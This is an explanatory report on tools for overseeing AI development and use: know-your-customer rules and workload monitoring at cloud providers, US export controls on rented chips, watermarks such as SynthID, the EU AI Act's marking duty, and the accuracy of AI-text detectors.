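Banks have to verify who their clients are before serving them, which is called a know-your-customer check. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar requirement for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips.

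The duty would apply only to customers who used more than a set number of operations, the basic calculations that a chip performs. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this number:

operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per second per chip

A customer who rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, uses about 10^24 operations. That is 1% of 10^26, the threshold that the US government set in 2023 for reporting large training runs. The bill shows only how long the customer had the chips, so the company renting them out also needs to measure or assume how many operations they performed per second.

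Cloud companies would verify the identities of customers above the threshold, check them for fraud, keep records on them and report any who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government would revise the threshold as training methods improved. Egan and Heim wanted it high enough to spare developers who were not working on the most advanced models. They also left inference out of their proposal, which was meant to find people who build powerful models, not people who use them.

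*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader role for cloud companies, comparing them to airlines and banks, which already keep records and check identities on a government's behalf. Cloud companies would protect models from theft, keep records of computing use, verify certain facts about customers and their work, and cut off customers who broke the rules. After an incident, investigators could use the records to connect a large computing job to a real organisation.

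Many leading AI developers own data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to this internal use too, so that a developer could not avoid them by failing to list itself as a customer. But the developer would then be reporting on itself, and a regulator would need some other way to check the report.

Both proposals rely on data that cloud companies mostly hold already, so Egan and Heim argue that the scheme would not sacrifice privacy. That is true of collecting the data but less so of sharing it, since a record that a small company has just rented 20,000 chips could reveal its plans to anyone who obtained it.

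Heim and Egan also suggested that cloud companies tell the government every six months how much computing power customers in each region rent, including customers below the threshold. A sharp rise in rentals by Chinese companies, for instance, could mean that developers were splitting large jobs to avoid being reported, or that they were moving small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. The government couldn't tell from regional totals alone which explanation was right.

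### Telling training from inference

Identifying what kind of computing job a customer is running is called workload classification. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can probably do it without reading the customer's code or data. The companies know which machines the customer reserved and for how long. They also monitor electricity use and network traffic to keep the equipment working, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are.

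Training and inference tend to leave different patterns. During the training of a large model, thousands of chips process different batches of data and repeatedly combine the resulting updates, so that every copy of the model stays the same. For a model with 100 billion parameters (individual weights), at two bytes per parameter, each copy produces about 200 gigabytes of updates at every step. During inference, the model stays fixed and each request can be answered separately.

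| Signal | Large training run | Large inference service |
|---|---|---|
| Use of chips | Thousands work on one job for weeks or months | Many small groups each run their own copy of the model |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy and regular, as copies exchange updates | Mostly within each group |
| Traffic with the internet | Little once the training data have arrived | A steady exchange of requests and answers |
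| Activity over a day | Nearly constant | Rises and falls with the number of users |

*Typical patterns, with many exceptions.*

The patterns can overlap. A company that uses a model to summarise millions of stored documents overnight is doing inference, but its chips are constantly busy and exchange little with the internet. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones. Generating those attempts is inference, so one training job can produce both patterns.

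No one knows how often workload classification would go wrong at this scale. Seferis and Fist (2026) note in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that researchers have tested classifiers on public records of cloud jobs, but that those records do not represent the training of the most advanced models.

Even a perfect classifier would not reveal what a model is for. Training a model to design medicines might use the same chips for the same time, with the same network traffic, as training one to design toxins. Heim and colleagues say that cloud companies cannot currently verify what data a customer trains on without direct access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but only if they cooperate. Inference has the same problem, since a chip does similar arithmetic whether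 the model is writing an ordinary email or a phishing email.

### Catching customers who split a large job

A customer who wants to stay below a reporting threshold can divide a large training run among several accounts or cloud companies. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid a report. They argue that it is probably detectable if five assumptions hold:

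- Fewer than ten cloud companies are able to run the largest training jobs.
- Those companies record the hardware, duration, speed and network traffic of each job.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator.
- The developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

One proposed method first checks each job against three limits: its total operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth (data capacity) of the links between its machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the proposed limit for a single job is 10^24. The speed limit would be about 10^18 operations a second, so that anyone who stayed below it would need at least three years to reach 10^26.

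Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, which takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. The developer has several ways to split it:

| How the developer splits the run | Operations per job | Operations per second per job | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 jobs, one after another | 5 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^19 | Speed |
| 20 jobs, side by side | 5 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^17 | Total |
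| 20 jobs side by side, in 10 successive rounds | 5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^17 | Neither |

In the last case, only the bandwidth limit would catch the jobs. Seferis and Fist would set it around the capacity of the fast links between modern AI chips. But many inference customers rent machines with the same links, so this limit could flag many of them. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. That argument is weaker when fast links alone can trigger a flag, because many more companies can afford those links.

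The method then adds up a customer's successive flagged jobs, as well as simultaneous flagged jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total operations or the combined speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

Cloud companies can count successive jobs together only if they know that the accounts belong to the same customer. The resellers that opened tens of thousands of Claude accounts show how badly cheap online services can fail at this. Linking accounts is probably easier when a customer rents thousands of chips, because that customer would have to sign contracts and pay many millions of dollars. Even so, a developer could use a set of front companies. It would still have to move the partly trained model from each job to the next, but transferring one large file would not be very conspicuous.

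Jobs that run side by side are easier to link to one another because they normally exchange a lot of data. If the model with 100 billion parameters took 100,000 training steps, each copy would send about 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) of updates. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that trained models of up to a billion parameters on four separate servers, with eight chips each, using about 500 times less communication. The same reduction would bring the 20 petabytes down to 40 terabytes, or about 5 megabytes a second over 100 days. Many ordinary websites send more than that, so an inspector would have to notice that the data came from a job resembling training or was sent at regular intervals.

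Seferis and Fist say their method fails if a developer trains parts of a model with almost no communication between them and combines the parts at the end. Researchers have done this with small models, but it is unclear whether it works for the most advanced ones.

Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better training methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^24 four years later. A fixed threshold would then miss it, but lowering the threshold would catch many more customers. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "likely feasible", but they base this on argument and report no tests on real cloud jobs.

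### How little computing power most uses need

Running a model, known as inference, takes far less computing power than training it. For each token, inference takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, and many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, because it also involves calculating how to change each parameter.

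Suppose someone uses a model with 30 billion active parameters to process 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 75 novels:

2 × (30 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 6 × 10^17 operations

The job takes 6 × 10^17 operations, which is six billionths of a training run of 10^26 operations. One chip sustaining 10^14 operations a second would finish it in 100 minutes. Real speeds vary a lot with the chip, the software, the length of the texts and the number of requests handled at once, but even at a tenth of that speed, one chip would finish in under a day.

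If the operators of the fake dating apps had run this model themselves, at 2,000 tokens for each of their 2.36 million messages, they would have needed only two or three chips.

| Use | Operations | Chips needed, at 10^14 operations a second each | What a cloud company would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 6 × 10^17 | One for 100 minutes | Nothing unusual |
| The fake dating apps | About 3 × 10^20 | Two or three for two weeks | A small customer like thousands of others |
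| A service handling 100 billion tokens a day for a year | About 2 × 10^24 | About 700 for a year | A large customer, but not the service's users |
| A training run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | About 32,000 for a year | A very large customer, probably training a model |

*The first three rows assume a model with 30 billion active parameters.*

Computing records are useful for finding the largest training runs and the companies that run large AI services. They are of almost no use for finding someone who writes malware, fakes news articles or plans an attack with AI, because these activities need so little computing power. They are also of almost no use for detecting some changes to a model. Seferis and Fist cite research showing that people can remove the safety training from an open-weight model with far less computing power than it took to build the model.

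A cloud company learns little about individual use from renting chips to an inference service, even a large one. If Anthropic rents 50,000 chips, the cloud company knows that Anthropic is using them, but the bill combines a schoolteacher's requests with a spy's. Someone with a powerful enough computer at home may not need to rent chips at all.

### US law from 2023 to 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to propose customer checks similar to those Egan and Heim had recommended. US cloud companies would have to identify foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would also have to identify their customers. The department published a proposal in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January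 2025.

The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export and confirmed this in 2014.

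For a time, there was also confusion about chip purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales. According to Quartz (2026), this raised the question of whether Chinese AI companies had bought advanced chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance stating that sellers still needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been exported in the meantime.

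A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the controls to rented chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving such companies must identify their end users.

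The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, in one data centre or several linked ones. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An earlier rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) puts Nvidia's H200 chip below 21,000 TPP, so a data centre would need more than 570 H200s to reach the threshold.

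A set of 570 chips is small for training but large for inference. If each chip sustained 10^14 operations a second, the set could process about 80 billion tokens a day with the model in the earlier example. Even at four times that speed, it would need about 14 years for a training run of 10^26 operations.

Inference is also easy to spread across data centres, because each request can go to a different one. A company that rented slightly less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres would apparently stay outside the rule. Training a single model that way would be much harder. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese developers may respond to the rule by training models in China and running them abroad.

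The rule depends on purpose only in that it requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products or posts to show someone. A data centre operator can ask whether a customer qualifies, but usage records may not confirm the answer, because companies can build recommender systems and language models from similar neural networks and run them on the same chips. The operator would need to trust the customer or inspect its software.

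Hidden ownership is another weakness. A Chinese company could rent chips through an apparently independent business in Singapore, and an exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the real use. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot ignore obvious signs. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received its chips. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, so any evidence of how well the rule works will come later.

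Some chips can also go to China legally. Since January 2026, the bureau has considered licences for chips such as the H200 case by case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions cap total shipments to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States. They also cover the recipient's procedures for screening out unauthorised remote users. The US government can count these chips as they leave, but it depends largely on data centres in China to learn who uses them.

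### What a chip's location shows

Smuggled chips are harder to count and reveal even less about their users. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that would be about a million chips. Such an estimate gives some indication of China's total computing power, but doesn't show which companies have the chips or what they run on them.

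Tang reports that US senators have introduced bills proposing that the Commerce Department track AI chips. One way to track a chip is to time its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply to a Singapore server that quickly. A late reply is less informative because a slow network could also have caused it. The method also fails if someone extracts the key from the chip.

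Location checks could help to find chips that have been moved, but not chips that are rented out remotely. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, raises both concerns. According to Tang, it is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. It also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. A chip in Malaysia would pass every location check while a company in Beijing used it, and the evidence of who was using it would be in the data centre's customer records.

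## Can a watermark show that AI produced something?

The company behind an AI model may put a watermark in the essays or pictures the model produces. A watermark is a statistical pattern that people don't notice but a matching detector can recognise. It may help when someone has only the finished work, with no account, connection or data centre to examine. Because the company designs the pattern, it can calculate how often that pattern would appear by chance in human work.

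### How a green-list watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a method for marking text that researchers still use as a standard comparison. A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one entry at random according to those probabilities. The watermark adds three steps before the pick:

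1. Software converts the previous token into a number, using a function that always gives the same number for the same token.
2. That number sets off a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share is called γ.
3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token, which makes the model more likely to pick one.

A word can be green in one sentence and red in the next, because the lists depend on the token before it. Anyone who has the same function and generator can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A person who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens about a γ share of the time, so the detector tests whether a text has suspiciously many:

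z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens in the text. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of random variation in that number.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. Unmarked texts of that length would average 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high.

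The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives about 1 in 75,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that relying on z produces more false positives than expected. Repetition can cause false positives too. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article gains a green token each time it repeats the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of tokens only once.

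A detection threshold of z = 4 gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, which is low enough to search for watermarked text even when it is rare. If 1 text in 10,000 carried the watermark and the detector caught 98% of those, about three-quarters of the texts it flagged would actually be watermarked.

### Why short or predictable text is hard to mark

The evidence builds up with length. Here is the same 65% share of green tokens in four texts:

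| Length in tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance of this in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 1.3 | about 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | about 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | about 1 in a billion |

*Calculated from z with γ = 0.5. For the shortest text, an exact calculation gives about 1 in 8.*

Predictable text is also hard to watermark. After "Barack", the model is so likely to write "Obama" that a small bonus for other words doesn't change its choice. The same is true of famous quotations and routine lines of code. A larger bonus would make the model start choosing wrong or awkward words.

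Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on about 500 news-style texts of 200 tokens each. The detector identified 98.4% of them, including every text in the three-quarters where the model had the most freedom in choosing words. In most of the texts it missed, the model had repeated human writing it had memorised.

That test used a small model, and today's models may leave less room for a watermark. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain about the next token, and that training on human feedback can have the same effect. Programming also leaves the least room for a watermark, and it made up more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025.

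### How Google's SynthID differs

Dathathri and colleagues describe SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses for text from its Gemini models. It chooses each token (a word or part of a word) through a small tournament instead of favouring a green list. In a three-round version, the software draws eight candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It pairs them at random, and a secret function gives each token a score of 0 or 1. The higher score in each pair wins, with ties settled at random. The winners go through two more rounds, each with a different function, and the last token left is added to the text.

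The functions depend on a secret key and the four preceding tokens. A detector with the key averages the scores of all the tokens in a text. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should score higher. The researchers generally used 30 rounds because each extra round adds evidence, though less than the one before.

The green list changes how likely the model is to use each word, which can make the writing worse. In SynthID's standard setting, each token remains as likely as before, on average across the possible random functions. Google compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, with and without the watermark, and found no loss of quality. The watermark is still hard to detect in short or predictable texts.

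SynthID also covers images, video and audio (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). Google hides the signal in the pixels or sound frequencies. It had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao also use the technology. Google opened a detector to the public in October. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) says the detector will soon support Apple's marks.

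The public detector accepts 20 file formats, but none is for text, so a teacher cannot use it to check an essay, even one that Gemini wrote. According to Google's *SynthID Detector*, the company has released its text watermarking software for other developers. Outsiders still cannot use that software to check Gemini's text, because a detector also needs the right key.

Google's terms also ban automated bulk checks, according to Rijo. A journalist can check one suspicious photo, but a researcher cannot run a million photos through the website to estimate how many came from AI.

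The detector's documentation gives no error rates. In Google's tests of an image watermark for partner companies, the detector found 99.72% of marked images after the most damaging alterations tested, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. People make about a million SynthID checks a day. If the same false positive rate applied and nearly all of those files were unmarked, almost 1,000 checks a day would be false alarms. Google says false alarms are very rare, so the real number may be much lower.

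### What a mark proves

A detected mark is strong evidence that a tool from a participating company generated or edited the file. It doesn't show who used the tool or why. A mark on the fake audio clip about La Paz's water supply could have shown that the recording was artificial, but not that Russian operators were involved. A mark also doesn't show that the content is false, since someone may have used AI only to remove a lamp post from a genuine photo.

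A provider could sometimes trace a text to an account. Dathathri and colleagues describe a method in which the provider stores everything a model writes and searches for a match, which raises privacy concerns. Researchers have also designed watermarks that carry a longer message, which a provider could use to embed an account number. Either method would make anonymous writing riskier, but would identify only an account.

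Even a detected watermark may not show which model produced a text. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) discuss forgery, in which someone without the key produces text that the detector accepts as marked. They also describe how a model can pick up a watermark by training on another model's marked text. For instance, if a developer trained its model on marked answers from Gemini, that model's own writing might set off Google's detector. This could help expose unauthorised distillation, but it also means a mark does not prove that Google's servers produced the text.

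### What a missing mark proves

A missing watermark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. The file may come from a model that doesn't use the watermark, or compression or editing may have damaged the signal. Suppose 500 of 1,000 pictures were made with AI, and the detector finds a mark in 200 of those. The other 800 pictures have no detected mark, but 300 of them were made with AI. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture came from AI from 50% to only about 38%.

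The count of marked pictures gives a minimum for the number of AI pictures in the collection. To estimate the total, a researcher also needs to know what share of AI pictures carry a readable mark, which is 40% in this example. A researcher who wrongly believed the share was 80% would estimate 250 AI pictures instead of 500.

Companies can also attach signed metadata, a record of how someone made or edited a file. The main standard is C2PA. The company signs the record with a secret key, which makes changes to the record easy to detect. The record can also hold far more detail than a typical watermark. But a screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and plain text copied from a chat window can't carry one. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, reports that Gemini now checks for C2PA records as well as SynthID marks.

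### Can a watermark be impossible to remove?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, nobody can build a "strong" watermark, one that an attacker cannot remove without clearly damaging the output. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a new version answers the original prompt as well as the old one did. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of them can lead to a wide range of other good answers.

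A useful detector rarely flags unmarked text, so marked texts must be a small fraction of all the good answers to a prompt. Someone who keeps making small changes to a marked answer, and rejects any that lower the quality, will therefore almost certainly end up with an unmarked one. They don't need to have the secret key or even know which watermark the company uses. The new text doesn't have to mean the same as the old one either. A student who wants to cheat, for example, can use any essay that would get the same grade.

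Zhang and colleagues tried this on three text watermarks. For the green-list method, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the detection threshold of 4. GPT-4, acting as a judge, only slightly preferred the original texts. The researchers expect attackers to become more successful as AI improves, because better models will also judge quality better.

The assumption about small changes is the easier one to question. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) presents the theorem as requiring that small changes can turn any good answer into any other without producing a bad one along the way. That seems likely for a loosely argued essay, but less likely for a sonnet or a complicated program, where changing one word or line can spoil the whole thing. But text that leaves the writer little freedom is also hard to watermark.

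In practice, most people will never try to remove a watermark. Someone who asks AI for a product description, for example, has little reason to care whether it has one. Light editing may not remove the watermark either. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that if all 1,000 tokens of a text were green, the 200 most damaging changes would still leave z at about 6.3. Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks can still help developers keep AI text out of their training data and make cheating and misinformation less convenient.

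This reply is persuasive for estimates of ordinary use, but much less so for investigations of deliberate deception, because people who are trying to deceive have the most reason to remove a mark. Trends are also harder to interpret when people can remove or avoid marks. If the share of marked essays at a university fell by half, students might be using AI less, or they might have learned to avoid the mark.

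### Watermarks inside open-weight models

The green list and SynthID both change how software picks each token. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls that software and can leave the watermark out. To mark such a model's text, the developer has to build the watermark into the weights. The developer can train the model on watermarked text until it produces the watermark on its own. Another method, GaussMark, makes small random changes to some of the weights, which slightly alter what the model writes.

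People often modify open-weight models after downloading them, and Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether the watermarks survived. They studied four common changes:

- Quantization stores each weight less precisely, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.
- Pruning sets some weights to zero.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually to make it better at a particular job.

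| Change to the model | Green-list pattern trained into the weights | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

*Share of marked texts detected when the detector wrongly flags 5% of unmarked ones. Fine-tuning results are for training that updated all the weights.*

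Quantization and pruning are meant to preserve the model's behaviour, so they mostly preserve the watermark too. Fine-tuning is meant to change that behaviour, so a hospital that fine-tuned a watermarked model on medical records could weaken the watermark without knowing it was there. The researchers generated only 100 texts for each result, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

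Two papers from the summer of 2026 report progress. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulated a merge at every step of training and adjusted the model so that the merged version would still produce the pattern. With one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points, and by up to 51, over ordinary watermark training at a false positive rate of 1%. The model's quality was no lower than with ordinary watermark training.

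Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% in the subject the model was learning, and to 28–40% in other subjects. Merging fine-tuned models trained with the new method recovered some of the lost signal. But Scharff and colleagues tested only models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and no more than a few merges in a row.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a score for each token. The method chooses between green lists based on the meaning of the preceding text, so a reworded passage should keep much of the pattern. After another AI model paraphrased text from a marked Llama 2 model, the detector still caught 91% of it at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 60% for the older method of training a green-list pattern into the weights.

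OpenStamp also withstood fine-tuning better than earlier methods in most tests, though it still weakened. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked Llama 2 model to follow instructions, the detector caught all of its news-style text but only 70% of its answers to instructions.

OpenStamp has two drawbacks. The detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and the unmarked original, so the developer must keep the original secret. Developers therefore cannot use it on models whose unmarked weights are already public. The scores the detector gives human writing also vary with the type of text, so no calculation like "1 in 90,000" applies to every document. Testers can measure the false positive rate on a sample of news articles, but it might be higher for legal contracts or schoolchildren's essays. This is a serious weakness when the result is used as proof against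 one person.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to put a mark that software can detect on the audio, images, video and text those systems generate. Organisations that use the systems must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but false depictions of people, places or events. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

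A code of practice explains how companies can comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the timetable:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The European Commission publishes the final code |
| 2 August 2026 | The disclosure duties begin, as does the marking duty for new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty begins for systems that were on the market before 2 August |
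| 2 February 2027 | Companies following the code must make their watermark detectors interoperable |

The code usually requires two kinds of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). This threshold makes statistical sense because a short text provides little evidence of a watermark. But it exempts most social media comments, including the kind that the Iranian operators generated in batches with ChatGPT.

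Companies must also offer a detector, normally free of charge. According to Freshfields, regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers must get free access with no limit on volume. That could make population estimates possible, which Google's public website does not. After the 2027 deadline, investigators should also no longer need to try every company's detector in turn.

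Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 50 is binding. The European Commission says signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. The Commission listed 266 organisations that had signed at least one part by 18 November 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the part about marking. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI were not on the list.

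The legal duty to mark output applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot or an image generator, not to the models inside them. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's open-weight model must therefore mark the chatbot's output, but a developer that publishes only the weights appears to have no such duty. According to Slaughter and May, another law firm, the code encourages model developers to build in marking and lets them sign voluntarily, whereas its first draft would have imposed firm obligations on those that signed. When someone downloads a model and runs it at home, the text it produces will carry a mark only if the developer chose to build one in and later changes to the model have not erased it.

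## Can AI-written text be recognised without a watermark?

Without a watermark, an AI-text detector can judge only from the wording whether AI wrote a text. The pattern it looks for is a by-product of how models write, so nobody can calculate in advance how often human writing will show the same pattern. Testers have to measure that rate, which varies with the detector, the kind of text and the writer.

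### What a detector measures

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The detector runs the text through a model and notes P, the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of log P) / N)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/8, the text's perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models usually pick likely words. But people sometimes write predictably too, for instance in routine legal documents or in a language they are still learning.

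Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) looked for stylistic differences in about 45,000 texts written by people and eight AI models. The AI texts used a more varied vocabulary and spread their words more evenly. A simple classifier using 14 such features was right more than 90% of the time for seven of the models, but only 79% of the time for GPT-OSS 120B.

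A detector produces a score and flags any text above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains why no threshold can remove every error. Some texts could have come from either a person or a model. If half the texts in a collection are human and half are AI, the lowest possible error rate is half the overlap:

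overlap = sum, over all possible texts, of the smaller of P(text | human) and P(text | AI)

With an overlap of 4%, even the best possible detector would misclassify 2% of the texts. Schnell also warns that a result such as "98% AI-generated" may be the share of sentences that resemble AI writing, or a score the company has converted to a percentage, rather than the probability that AI wrote the text.

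### How often the leading detectors are wrong

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from four AI models. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages from before 2022 and 594 passages from three newer models. Half of its AI passages came from simple prompts. For the other half, the model read five passages by one author and then imitated that author's style.

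| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human news articles wrongly flagged, 2025 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Human Amazon reviews wrongly flagged, 2025 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Human passages wrongly flagged, 2026 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text from a simple prompt missed, 2026 | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |
| AI imitations of an author missed, 2026 | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI imitations of scientific authors missed, 2026 | 25% | 24% | 29% |

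The 2025 figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's best threshold using the same texts they tested it on. Pangram's error rates stayed close to zero at other thresholds too. A detector that wrongly flags none of 495 human-written passages could still have a false positive rate as high as about 0.6%. Even so, these detectors are far better than RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, which flagged between 31% and 78% of the human-written passages, depending on the genre.

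### Why a collection is easier to judge than an author

Suppose a detector flags 12% of a university's essays. It catches a share s = 90% of AI essays and has a false positive rate of f = 1%. The correction for population estimates gives:

true share = (share flagged − f) / (s − f) = (0.12 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 12.4%

Out of 1,000 essays, about 124 are AI-written. The detector misses 12 of them and flags about nine human-written ones. These errors nearly cancel out in the estimated total, but about nine students are still wrongly identified as having used AI.

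Those students would also find it hard to prove their innocence. A plagiarism checker can point to the copied source, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that an AI-text detector provides no evidence that anyone can check. A detector's flags are also less reliable when fewer essays are AI-written. In an example from Schnell, 95% of flags are correct when half of all essays are AI-written, but only about 16% are correct when 1% of essays are.

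Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions decide how many false accusations they can accept, then set a detector's threshold to match. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much more AI text. Among 20,000 essays written without AI, that limit would still allow 100 false flags. A flag can justify asking a student for drafts or a conversation about the essay, but it isn't enough evidence to punish them.

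### Why editing makes estimates unreliable

In the university example, a false positive rate of 2% instead of 1% would lower the estimate from 12.4% to 11.4%. But if the detector caught only 60% of AI essays instead of 90%, the estimate would rise to 18.6%. The catch rate, s, is also harder to measure. Researchers can measure false positives on text written before ChatGPT existed, but they have no comparable collection of recent texts whose writers' AI use is known, so they usually have to generate their own AI samples. These may be easier to detect than a draft that a person and a model have both revised.

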